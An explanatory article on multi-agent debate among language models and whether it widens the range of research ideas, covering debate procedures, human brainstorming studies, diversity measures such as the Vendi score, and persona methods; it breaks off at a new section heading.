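# Debate among language-model agents as a source of new ideas

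## Debate between language-model agents and the claim that it makes them creative

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to produce text. In multi-agent debate, several instances of a model answer the same question separately, read and criticise one another's answers, and revise their own. A last step picks one output. Researchers introduced the method in 2023, mainly to reduce wrong answers. Others then applied it to tasks that have no right answer, such as proposing research ideas or writing stories, expecting a group to come up with more than a single model does. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, presents debate as a way to bring diverse perspectives to a research idea. Chen, Tong and colleagues evaluated more than 10,000 research proposals from such groups for *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026),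 which calls the assumption that interaction widens the search for ideas "largely unexamined".

### One debate, step by step

In this field, an agent is one instance of a language model with its own instructions and its own view of the conversation. Several agents can run on the same model. They then differ because each receives different text and because a model ordinarily picks each next word at random, weighted by probability. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, sorts debate systems by the profile each agent is given, whose messages each agent reads, and how the system produces a single final answer.

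Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, write the common version down compactly. Take $N$ agents, all running on a model $M$, and a prompt $x$. At the start, agent $i$ answers without seeing anyone else's work:

$$y_i^{(0)} = M(x)$$

In each later round $t$, up to a last round $R$, the agent revises its answer with the others' previous answers in view. If $P_i^{(t-1)}$ stands for the set of answers that agent $i$ can see,

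$$y_i^{(t)} = M\left(x, P_i^{(t-1)}\right)$$

In the standard form, each agent receives every other agent's answer, and all agents write at the same time. After round $R$, a selection step takes one final output from the $N$ answers. A run is a complete pass from the prompt to the final output. With three agents and two rounds of revision, a run takes nine calls to the model, and usually a tenth to select the final output.

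Suppose three agents are prompted to design a study of why some street trees die young. Agent A proposes measuring how hard-packed the soil is around dead and living trees. Agent B proposes tracing each tree to the nursery that grew it. Agent C proposes finding out who waters the trees by comparing those outside occupied shops with those outside empty ones. In round 1, each agent reads the other two proposals. A objects that nurseries may not keep records, but still adds nursery of origin to its soil survey. B adds soil measurements to its plan. C objects that A and B are looking for the cause only in the soil or the tree, and keeps its own plan. In round 2, A and B, whose plans are now nearly the same, each add a question about watering. C reads their plans and writes a similar one, in which the shopkeepers are just one item on a survey form. A judge, which is another instance of the model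 instructed to compare the three plans, picks A's.

The winning plan is more robust than any of the three initial proposals, but the odd idea that a tree's life depends on its human neighbours has almost disappeared from it. The procedure doesn't determine which of these effects will dominate.

Debate systems differ more in how they choose a winner than in how they run the rounds. Tillmann finds that most use a majority vote, a judge or consensus, where the debate stops once no agent disagrees. Voting works when answers can match exactly, as numbers can. Research plans hardly ever match, so Nguyen and colleagues use a judge, which runs on the same model as the debaters. Chen and colleagues have an editor agent write up the discussion as a single proposal, so it can be a blend that no agent put forward.

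### Origins in questions with right answers

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) aimed to reduce invented facts and reasoning errors. In most of their experiments, they ran three copies of GPT-3.5, a model then behind ChatGPT, for two rounds. Between rounds, they gave each agent the other agents' solutions and asked it to update its response, using those solutions as additional advice.

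One of their worked examples is to count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent made an algebra mistake and got 225. The other got 595, the correct total. After reading that solution, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and got 560. After one more exchange, it also got 595.

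Du and colleagues compared debate with a single answer and with a single agent that reviewed its own answer. Where answers could match exactly, they also compared it with a majority vote among agents that never saw one another's answers. The figures are percentages.

| Task | One agent | One agent, self-review | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
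| Grade-school maths problems | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| Exam questions across many subjects | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Valid chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

Debate also came first on a sixth task, choosing strong chess moves. The most informative comparison is with the vote, which combines several agents' answers without any discussion. On arithmetic, the vote added two points to a single agent's score, while debate added almost fifteen. On the grade-school problems, the vote achieved half of debate's gain, and with a hundred problems and error margins near four points, the remaining gap could be noise. Debate also had the advantage of more calls to the model.

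The agents almost always converged on one answer. Sometimes every agent started out wrong and the group still reached the right answer, so debate did more than spread a correct answer that one agent already had. In other cases the group settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. Du and colleagues describe the agents as "agreeable" and suspect that training on human feedback made them so. Prompts that encouraged agents to stick to their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. In a small trial with two different models, ChatGPT alone solved 14 of 20 maths problems, Google's Bard alone solved 11, and the two solved 17 by debating.

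Liang and colleagues (2023) introduced the link with creativity in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. Psychologists use "divergent thinking" to mean producing many different answers to an open question. Liang and colleagues observed that once a model is confident in an answer, asking it to reflect produces no new thoughts, even if the answer is wrong. They called this "degeneration of thought" and proposed having a different agent review the answer, with instructions to disagree. In their set-up, an affirmative and a negative debater take turns, each seeing the whole debate so far. After every round, a judge decides whether a correct solution has emerged. If none has emerged by the final round, the judge extracts an answer from the record.

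In one example, a circle rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. It turns four times, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn of its own. When the model reviewed its own work, it confirmed the tempting but wrong answer of three. In the debate, the opposing agent pointed out the extra turn. On 200 such trick questions, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-review and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 51.0% without debate. The second test used Chinese sentences whose literal translation is wrong, such as one that means destroying an enemy division but literally translates as eating it up. For sentences with an ambiguous word, human raters gave the translations from debate 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.14 for GPT-3.5 alone and 3.41 for GPT-4.

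Liang and colleagues reported that a diversity score rose from 19.3 under self-review to 49.7 under debate. The score measures how little the wording of two translations of one sentence overlaps, from 0 for identical texts to 100 for texts that share no phrases. This is weak evidence of divergent thinking as psychologists define it, because different wordings of a sentence need not express different ideas. Part of the increase also follows from the instructions, since the debater that produced the second translation was told to disagree with the first.

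All this evidence comes from tasks in which some answers are right, or at least clearly better than others. Agreement among the agents is a sign that the method works on such tasks, but a researcher looking for hypotheses may want the agents to end up disagreeing.

### What "creative" means, and the conjecture

The usual definition of creativity requires both novelty and usefulness. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, a survey of the field by Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), applies this definition to science by treating an idea as novel to the degree that it departs from existing knowledge, and as valuable if it is correct, plausible, feasible or useful. A random string of technical terms can be new but isn't useful, and a textbook result is useful but isn't new, so neither is creative.

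Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity by what happens to the rules of a field. Combinational creativity (Shahhosseini and colleagues write "combinatorial") joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system. Exploratory creativity finds an unnoticed possibility within accepted rules, such as a new chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules to allow ideas that the old ones excluded, as when geometers developed new geometries by dropping Euclid's axiom about parallel lines.

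Shahhosseini and colleagues conjecture that debate among agents with diverse perspectives may expand the space of ideas and "challenge entrenched domain assumptions", and that such systems could thereby approach transformational creativity. Many builders of debate systems leave this hope implicit. Shahhosseini and colleagues base it on complexity science, which holds that interacting parts, such as a group of debating agents, can show behaviour that nobody could predict from the parts in isolation. They call the view speculative, describe their matching of methods to Boden's three kinds of creativity as expected tendencies, and write that transformational creativity remains elusive for current systems.

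The argument from emergence is weaker than it looks, because emergent behaviour can make a group's ideas less varied as well as more varied. Du and colleagues saw agents start with different answers and converge on one, which is also group behaviour that no agent shows alone. The conjecture that debate makes agents creative combines two conjectures, and it needs evidence beyond emergence.

The first claim is that debate widens the range of ideas, which a researcher can test by comparing ideas with one another. The range within a run is how much the agents' answers differ during a single debate, and the range across runs is how much the final outputs differ when someone repeats the whole debate on the same prompt. In the street-tree example, the range within a run is the spread among the plans of A, B and C, and the range across runs is the spread among the winning plans of, say, fifteen separate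 debates. A user who keeps only the winning plans doesn't see the range within a run.

The second conjecture is that debate makes agents question what a field takes for granted. A single idea can be enough to do this, so the range of a system's ideas does not show whether it has broken an assumption. A system might produce a hundred distinct soil surveys, all based on the assumption that the cause lies in the soil, or it might return the same heretical proposal every time.

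### Human groups and the brainstorming puzzle

Psychologists tested a claim similar to the first conjecture on people long before language models existed. In the 1950s Alex Osborn, an advertising executive, promoted brainstorming, in which a group calls out as many ideas as possible, the wilder the better, builds on earlier ideas and withholds all criticism. He claimed that an average person thinks up twice as many ideas in such a group as alone.

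Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, describe how Taylor, Berry and Block tested Osborn's claim in 1958. Some people brainstormed for twelve minutes in groups of four and others did so alone. The experimenters then pooled the ideas of four solitary people, counting duplicates once, to form a "nominal group". The nominal groups had nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones, which is close to the reverse of what Osborn claimed. Nominal groups did better in 18 of the 22 experiments that Diehl and Stroebe list. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. The results for quality are less clear. Nominal groups scored higher in all six studies that added up the quality scores of every idea, but that sum grows with the number of ideas, and measures such as average quality gave no consistent result.

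Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations for why people who talk in a group produce about half as many ideas as the same number working alone. Members might leave the work to others (free riding), fear the group's judgement (evaluation apprehension), or be held up because only one person can speak at a time (production blocking). Their fourth experiment imposed production blocking on people who sat alone. Sixty students, in groups of four, had fifteen minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Groups in one room averaged 56 ideas, and nominal groups, whose members worked alone, averaged 106. Other students sat in separate rooms with lights that showed who was speaking. Those who had to wait until all the lights were off produced 38 ideas per four people if they could hear the others and 46 if they could not. Those allowed to ignore the lights produced 103. Each condition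 had only three groups, but the gap between waiting and not waiting was very large. Hearing the others made no significant difference.

Later work, including *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), largely kept blocking as the main explanation for the loss. Some psychologists instead suspected social causes, because the loss is greater in larger groups, when an experimenter is present, and when members speak into a tape recorder instead of writing. Defenders of the blocking explanation replied that real groups always take turns and nominal groups never do, so these factors only strengthen or weaken the effect of blocking. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, proposed that the delay between having an idea and saying it interferes with thinking of the next one.

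A practical remedy is the nominal group technique, which the management researchers André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven published in 1971. Members first write down ideas alone and in silence. They then take turns reading their ideas out for a shared list, discuss the list mainly to clarify it, and rank the items privately. The basic debate between agents already includes the first step, because every agent answers before it reads the others' answers.

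Blocking, the best-supported cause of lost ideas in human groups, hardly applies to language-model agents. In the standard procedure, all agents write at once. Even when they take turns, as in the set-up of Liang and colleagues, a model does no work between calls, so it has no half-formed thought to lose while it waits. Free riding in the human sense requires a wish to save effort, but an agent can leave the group just as short of ideas by repeating another agent's answer. Evaluation apprehension requires fear, but training that rewards agreeable replies can be expected to have a similar effect whether or not a model feels any.

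The human findings therefore don't predict whether debate will help or hurt agents. The main cause of the loss in human groups is absent among agents, but the benefit of working apart may also be smaller for them, since four students bring different experiences to a question while four copies of a model share all their training. The control group from the human studies is still useful. An experimenter can test whether reading one another's answers helps by comparing the ideas from a debate with the pooled ideas of agents that never saw each other's answers. For a fair comparison, both sides get the same number of model calls. Three agents that each answer once and revise twice make nine calls, so the control group needs nine independent answers.

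## Counting how many different ideas a system produces

A report that debate made a system "more creative" can refer to the quality of individual ideas, the range of ideas within a run, or the range across runs. A rater can judge the quality of an idea without reading any others, but both kinds of range are properties of a set of ideas.

Suppose two laboratories each run the street-tree debate fifteen times. In the first laboratory's system, the agents finish every run with three different plans, on soil, nurseries and watering, but the judge always picks the soil survey. The plans therefore vary widely within each run, while the winners don't vary across runs. In the second laboratory's system, the agents agree by the end of each run, on soil in five runs, nurseries in five and watering in five, so the plans hardly vary within a run but vary widely across runs. Both laboratories end up with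 forty-five plans, fifteen of each kind, so you can't tell from the pooled plans which system produced them.

If the first laboratory adds another round, each agent may repair more faults in its plan and also borrow more from the others. In that case, quality rises but the range of ideas within a run falls. The range within a run can also differ from the range across runs. Chen and colleagues describe discussions that became more varied from round to round, even though the final proposals of separate runs stayed similar. A wide range does not show that the ideas are new, because ten different textbook explanations also have a wide range.

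### From similarity to a count

To measure range automatically, a researcher needs a number for how alike two ideas are. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text's meaning, which a model trained for this purpose computes so that similar texts lie close together. Each list can be pictured as an arrow from a common starting point. The cosine similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ depends on the angle between their arrows:

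$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they stand at right angles, which researchers read as "unrelated".

In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) turn these similarities into an effective number of distinct items, starting from a measure used in ecology. If $p_i$ is the share of species $i$ in a forest, ecologists compute the effective number of species as $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$. The result is 4 for four equally common species and barely above 1 if one species accounts for nearly every tree.

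Ideas do not come sorted into species, so Friedman and Dieng replace the shares with numbers computed from the similarities. For $n$ ideas, let $K$ be the table with the similarity of ideas $i$ and $j$ in row $i$, column $j$. Divide every entry by $n$. An eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is a number $\lambda$ for which some list of weights $w$, not all zero, satisfies $(K/n)\,w = \lambda w$, so that multiplying by the matrix only rescales the list. The eigenvalues of $K/n$ are never negative and add up to 1, as shares do. The Vendi score puts them into the ecologists' formula, counting $0 \log 0$ as 0:

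$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

Take three plans, of which A and B are identical and C is unrelated to both:

$$\frac{K}{3} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by the list $(1, 1, 0)$ gives $(2/3, 2/3, 0)$, so one eigenvalue is 2/3. The list $(0, 0, 1)$ comes back multiplied by 1/3, and $(1, -1, 0)$ comes back as zeros. The eigenvalues are therefore 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is

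$$\exp\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{3}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log 3\right) \approx 1.89$$

It falls short of 2 because one of the two distinct plans takes up two thirds of the set.

The calculation is the same for partly similar ideas. For two ideas with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the list $(1, 1)$ gives the eigenvalue $(1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9$ and $(1, -1)$ gives $(1 - 0.8)/2 = 0.1$, so the score is about 1.38.

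A hundred plans also have a Vendi score of 1.38 if ninety are copies of one plan and ten are copies of an unrelated one, since the eigenvalues are again 0.9 and 0.1. If only one plan in the hundred differs, the score drops to 1.06. Because a single idea that questions a field's assumptions barely raises the score, it is a poor test of whether debate makes agents question those assumptions. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of measures, some of which give rare items more weight.

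### Why figures from different studies cannot be compared

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all items are identical, to the number of items $n$, when no two have anything in common, so three plans can score at most 3 and fifty at most 50. Larger sets score higher even when their ideas are equally alike. If every pair of plans has a cosine similarity of 0.7, three plans score 1.89, the same as the set with two identical plans, and fifty score about 5.75.

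A three-agent debate of nine calls ends with three answers, whereas nine independent calls end with nine. The larger set can have a higher count of different ideas just because it is larger. An experimenter testing whether reading one another's work made the agents' answers more alike should therefore compare the debate's three answers with sets of three drawn from the nine, but should keep all nine when measuring how many ideas a given number of calls produces.

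The score also depends on the embedding. Chen and colleagues scored one collection of proposals at 8.08 with an embedding model from OpenAI and at 5.85 with an open-source one. Both scores are well below twenty, the number of research topics the proposals covered. The formula gives a full count only when items are unrelated, and proposals written to one template in neighbouring areas of AI research never are in the sense it requires. When Chen and colleagues scored the same kind of group one topic at a time, the average was 2.76. All three figures are correct, but none is the number of ideas the group had. Scores are useful for comparing sets of the same size, produced from the same prompts and scored with the same embedding.

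Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise gets a high score. Off-topic text can also raise the measured range, so quality needs to be measured as well.

### Other measures, and whether people agree with them

Many studies use simpler measures, such as mean pairwise distance, which is the average of one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of ideas. This measure becomes less sensitive as variety grows. In a large set made up of equally common, unrelated ideas, the mean distance is about 0.5 for two distinct ideas, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8. Mean distance can also miss duplicates. Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, and one ranked among the most varied by mean distance but last by Vendi score. Most of its molecules had little in common, but it had also produced clusters of identical or nearly identical ones.

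Distance from the group's centre is one minus the average cosine between each idea's embedding and the mean of all the embeddings. Chen and colleagues present it as a separate measure of whether a group has converged, but for embeddings of length 1 it gives almost the same information as mean pairwise distance. The average cosine with the centre is then the square root of the average cosine over all pairs, if each idea also counts as paired with itself. Their figures fit this relationship, since a mean pairwise distance of 0.311 goes with a distance from the centre of 0.170, which is $1 - \sqrt{1 - 0.311}$.

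Self-BLEU measures variety in wording without using embeddings. It is based on BLEU, a measure devised for grading machine translation, which scores a text by how many short word sequences it shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each text in a set against all the others and averages the results, so a high value means little variety. Because it compares only wording, it can misjudge the variety of ideas. "Dry soil kills young trees" and "saplings die for want of water" express the same idea but hardly overlap. Self-BLEU would also be high for two plans that differ only in testing the soil for salt or for lead, even though they test different hypotheses.

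Chen and colleagues checked the three embedding measures against human judgement. Five doctoral students in AI compared pairs of proposal sets, without knowing which kind of group had written them, and chose the set with more diverse research ideas. Each student judged 100 pairs. The Vendi score matched the majority's choice in 87% of cases, distance from the centre in 82% and mean pairwise distance in 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few comparisons, the Vendi score's lead could be due to chance, and the other two results hardly count as separate evidence. Because the students only chose the more varied set in each pair, the test can support a claim that one procedure gives a wider range of ideas than another, but not that it gives twice as many.

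In a larger test, *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) used texts whose variety was controlled. The researchers built series of five collections of Wikipedia sentences. In one series the number of topics increased, in another the sentences were spread over the topics with varying evenness, and in a third the topics came from increasingly separate domains. They checked whether each of 21 measures put the five collections in the right order. They advise against mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, and rank the Vendi score second as an all-round measure, behind Graph Entropy, which treats the texts as a network. The results depended on the embedding, and mean pairwise distance did reasonably well with one of the alternatives. Each collection also held 10,000 single sentences, so the texts were far more numerous and much shorter than in a set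 of three research plans of several paragraphs each.

### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They collected 50 responses to each request from every model and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to one request was above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models repeat themselves and converge on similar ideas. This would limit what a debate could gain from mixing models.

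A similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline, which is the similarity to expect if the responses did not share an idea. *Artificial Hivemind* used random pairs of responses to different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) objected that almost any two answers to the same question would score higher, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary whether or not they share an idea. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* itself calls the random pairs "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence".

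Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from responses that Jiang's team had shared with them. They looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. For 50 requests, they separated ideas by grouping the embeddings. This method uses the same embeddings to define the ideas and to measure their similarity, so they also had a language model sort responses to 15 requests by reading only the text. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second. The share of these pairs above 0.8 was 32% with the first method and 20% with the second.

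Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of same-request pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate among pairs with different ideas. Models therefore repeat ideas more than the stricter baseline would predict, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

Cosine is also unreliable for single pairs. Given one pair of responses that shares an idea and one that doesn't, according to the language model's labels, the sharing pair has the higher cosine only about 73% of the time. Sorting the ideas by content is more informative. Jiang and colleagues had illustrated their claim with metaphors about time, which seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each response compared time to. In 750 responses from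 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% used a river. In 2,150 of the original responses, 90.2% used a river, and weaving appeared in only 3.3%. The responses were heavily concentrated, but in one group rather than two. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

Nobody yet knows whether people would do better. They might also choose the river, which is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

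Experiments on debate can use independent answers from the same models as a control group, so they don't need human answers. Both sets of answers share a topic, a format and the models' usual style. If the debated answers are more alike, the shared prompt can't explain the difference.

Even with a good baseline, a higher score may not mean more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With that wording, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, computed on the pooled responses, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, based on labels from a language model, rose from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could easily be due to chance. The most common idea became less common among the responses that the labelling model could classify. But under the strongest rewordings it could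 not classify 39% to 45% of responses, up from 20%, so the count may have missed some new ideas. The embeddings spread out, but it was unclear how much of this came from new ideas and how much from new phrasing.

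## Giving agents different perspectives: personas, thinking styles and different models

Agents that start a debate with nearly the same plan have little to disagree about, so designers try to make them differ before they read one another's work. Designers can rely on random sampling, give each agent a persona or a way of thinking, give the agents different source material, or run them on different models.

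### What each method changes in the computation

Given the text so far, a language model computes a score $z_w$ for every word $w$ that could come next. It then draws one word with probability

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all possible words $v$. The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. A word that scores two points above another comes up about 55 times as often at a temperature of 0.5, seven times as often at 1, and less than three times as often at 2. Agents with the same prompt start from the same scores, so only chance separates them. If a soil survey is the likeliest street-tree plan for one agent, it is the likeliest for all of them.

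Raising the temperature doesn't reliably widen the range of ideas. Chen and colleagues ran three-agent discussions at three temperatures and scored 50 proposals per topic. The average Vendi score was 3.39 at a temperature of 0.3, 3.09 at 0.7 and 3.45 at 1.0. The runs at 0.7 came from an earlier stage of the study, so the lower score may have another cause.

A persona is a few sentences in the agent's instructions that describe who it is. The model computes its scores from all the text in view, so a persona changes the scores but not the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the notation used earlier, $M(x)$ becomes $M(x, p_i)$, where $p_i$ is agent $i$'s persona. Telling a model that it is a soil chemist adds no knowledge of chemistry, but it makes words about soil more probable. A thinking style is also extra text, but it describes a procedure instead of a person. One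 agent might be told to reason by analogy and another to start from what could go wrong. The cognitive lenses that Nguyen and colleagues give their agents are thinking styles.

Source material is text too, but it can contain facts that the model never learned. If agent A reads soil measurements and agent C reads the council's watering records, each can propose ideas that the other has no basis for. Only using a different model changes the parameters. The computation becomes $M_i(x)$, so two agents can give different scores to the same next word after the same text.

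### Roles in LLM Discussion

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Discussion*, combined personas with a script for the conversation. GPT-4 wrote roles such as Visionary Millionaire, Futurist and Environmentalist. Other roles came from Six Thinking Hats, a workshop method in which a red hat stands for emotions and a green one for innovation. Four agents, all GPT-3.5, talked for five rounds. In the initiation phase, each agent was given the task and told that it was in a group discussion with teammates. In the discussion phase, each agent read the others' latest answers and built on them. In the convergence phase, each agent was prompted for a final list of creative answers.

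The agents took four creativity tests designed for people. They had to find uses for an object such as a fork, list things that fit a description such as "round", say how two things are alike, and solve open scientific tasks such as improving a bicycle. Lu and colleagues compared the discussion with a single agent and with the debate method of Du and colleagues. A model judge and human raters scored originality from 1 to 5.

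| Test | Judge: one agent | Judge: debate | Judge: discussion | People: one agent | People: debate | People: discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 3.47 | 3.73 | 4.44 | 2.50 | 3.80 | 3.84 |
| Instances | 2.46 | 2.61 | 3.65 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 3.46 |
| Similarities | 2.66 | 2.81 | 3.29 | 1.97 | 1.90 | 2.96 |
| Scientific | 3.18 | 3.52 | 3.95 | 2.20 | 3.00 | 2.95 |

The discussion's answers seemed more original than those from ordinary debate, but they did not clearly cover a wider range. The judge ranked the discussion first on every test, while people saw a clear advantage over ordinary debate on only two. The judge also counted how many categories the answers covered, which is closer to a measure of range. The discussion and the debate were almost level on three tests, and the debate led on the scientific one, with 6.75 categories to 5.91.

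It is also unclear how much the roles contributed. The roles alone and the three phases alone each beat both the single agent and ordinary debate on originality and detail, and combining them gave the best result on only four of eight measures.

### Ordinary people against famous founders

Newer experiments leave out discussion and test how personas affect ideas that agents produce independently. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared 99 people with three sets of 99 separate GPT-4o sessions. Each person or session proposed ten fitness products, one after another. The first set of sessions had no personas. The second had "creative" personas, which were 99 fitness entrepreneurs such as Chip Wilson, the founder of Lululemon. The third had ordinary personas drawn at random from a public collection, including an award-winning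 ink chemist and a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

For their main measure, Deng and colleagues had a language model sort every idea by type of fitness, psychological need and form of product, which allows 810 combinations. They avoided embeddings because embeddings are sensitive to wording. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a cosine similarity of 0.71, while two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had only 0.37. The table gives the number of different combinations in all 990 ideas, the average number among ten first ideas, and the rate at which each further idea in a session added new categories (at most 3).

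| Source of the ideas | Combinations, all ideas | Combinations, ten first ideas | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 8.99 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 89 | 5.98 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, creative personas | 164 | 8.51 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 208 | 9.47 | 0.88 |

People's first ideas differ more than the plain model's because each person knows different things, while every session of the model draws on the same knowledge. After the first idea, people and the model explore equally slowly. Early ideas hold back later ones, which psychologists call fixation. Ordinary personas made the first ideas more varied but worsened fixation, perhaps because the persona stays in the model's context and keeps steering the session the same way.

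To explain why an ink chemist would be a more useful persona than a fitness entrepreneur, Deng and colleagues suggest that texts often mention famous founders together, so their names lead the model to similar ideas. On this view, a persona directs the model's search, and the real person's creativity makes no difference.

The advantage of ordinary personas shrank when Deng and colleagues repeated the study with gpt-5.6-sol, a newer reasoning model, which generates a long internal text before it answers. The two kinds of persona no longer differed on first ideas, but the ordinary ones kept a smaller lead across the full sets of ideas. Without personas, ten first ideas from the newer model covered 4.22 categories on average, compared with 8.71 for GPT-4o and 14.29 for people. A single idea fills three categories, so the newer model proposed nearly the same product ten times. In contrast, Terwiesch,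 Meincke and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* that newer models produce more varied product ideas. They measured the distance between ideas within a set rather than between first ideas from separate sessions, so both findings could be right.

Deng and colleagues reduced fixation with a version of chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model work in explicit steps. The model listed ten short titles, made them bolder and more distinct, and then wrote them up. Combined with ordinary personas, this method raised the rate of new categories from 0.88 to 1.07, and 83 sessions covered 240 combinations, while 83 people covered 196. People who followed a similar procedure did not improve. The model's improvement over personas alone was smaller when it produced the ideas one at a time, so part of the gain came from writing all ten together.

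No agent in these experiments read ideas from another session. In a debate, the persona stays in the agent's instructions through every round, so it might help the agent keep an unusual plan, or it might just make the agent repeat itself.

### Choosing a set of personas, or a set of answers

A common way to get varied personas is to have a model write them. In *The Virtual Roundtable*, Dorn, Khan and Mumford (2026) at Meta generated 13 personas, including a Busy Working Parent and an Accessibility Advocate, for a brainstorm about smart glasses. The descriptions had an average cosine similarity of 0.68, which Dorn and colleagues took to mean that the personas differed meaningfully. They ran a single session without a comparison group, so the study can't show whether differences between descriptions led to different ideas.

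Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, tested that link by choosing personas as a set. One of their methods picks the set $S$ of $k$ personas whose two closest members are as far apart as possible:

$$\max_{|S|=k} \; \min_{p,q \in S,\; p \neq q} d(p,q)$$

Here $d(p,q)$ is the distance between the embeddings of personas $p$ and $q$. An "evolutionary" method first enlarges the pool by having a language model repeatedly rewrite personas to make them less like the rest, then uses the rule above to select from the enlarged pool. Neither method takes the task into account.

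Moon and colleagues had Gemma 4, an open model, write 25 uses for each object in the Alternative Uses Task, the same kind of test as finding uses for a fork. They measured diversity by the size of the region that the answers' embeddings covered, after reducing them to five dimensions. Evolved personas raised diversity by 78.8% compared with the task without personas, from 1.42 to 2.53, while personas picked at random raised it by only 8.7%, so most of the gain came from choosing the set. The creativity score from a model judge rose from 2.72 to 2.96 with random personas and to 3.10 with evolved ones, so random personas gave more than half of that gain. Rated usefulness fell by about 5%.

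The 78.8% figure does not mean 78.8% more ideas. On another set of open-ended requests, Moon and colleagues reported Vendi scores, which estimate how many responses are effectively different, for 50 responses. The score rose from 1.39 with no persona to 2.17 with random personas and 2.81 with evolved ones, so even with evolved personas the 50 responses amounted to fewer than three different ones.

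On the uses task, a prompt that pushed for creativity raised diversity more than any persona set did. Adding evolved personas to that prompt raised diversity by a further 18.6%, to 6.11, so the prompt alone scored about 5.2, twice as high as the evolved personas alone. But the combination produced less useful ideas, with a usefulness score of 3.38 compared with 4.30 for the task without personas or the creativity prompt. An experiment testing whether personas widen the range of ideas therefore needs a control group whose prompt asks just as forcefully for unusual ideas.

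In these tests, too, the agents answered independently. For comparison, Moon and colleagues also tested Diverse Multi-Agent Debate, a method that varies how the agents reason. On the open-ended requests, it had a Vendi score of 1.56, or 1.81 with evolved personas added, while the evolved personas alone had a score of 2.81. The debate method also changed the instructions, so its lower score doesn't show that exchanging answers reduced the variety.

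Another option is to leave the agents alike and choose among their first answers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, drew ten answers to each question from one model and started a five-agent debate with the set of five that contained the most distinct answers. With Qwen 2.5, the average number of distinct starting answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61, but the share of questions for which at least one agent started with the right answer rose from 79% to 91%. In 16 comparisons, covering eight test scores for each of two models, debates that started this way beat ordinary debate 15 times and a majority vote without debate 11 times. Some of that advantage may come from drawing ten answers instead of five.

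An extra distinct answer helps on such questions because it may be the correct one. This reasoning applies only partly to research ideas. More varied starting plans give a debate more to work with, but the selection step would need embeddings or categories to tell the plans apart and a way to check their quality.

### Do different models add more than different personas?

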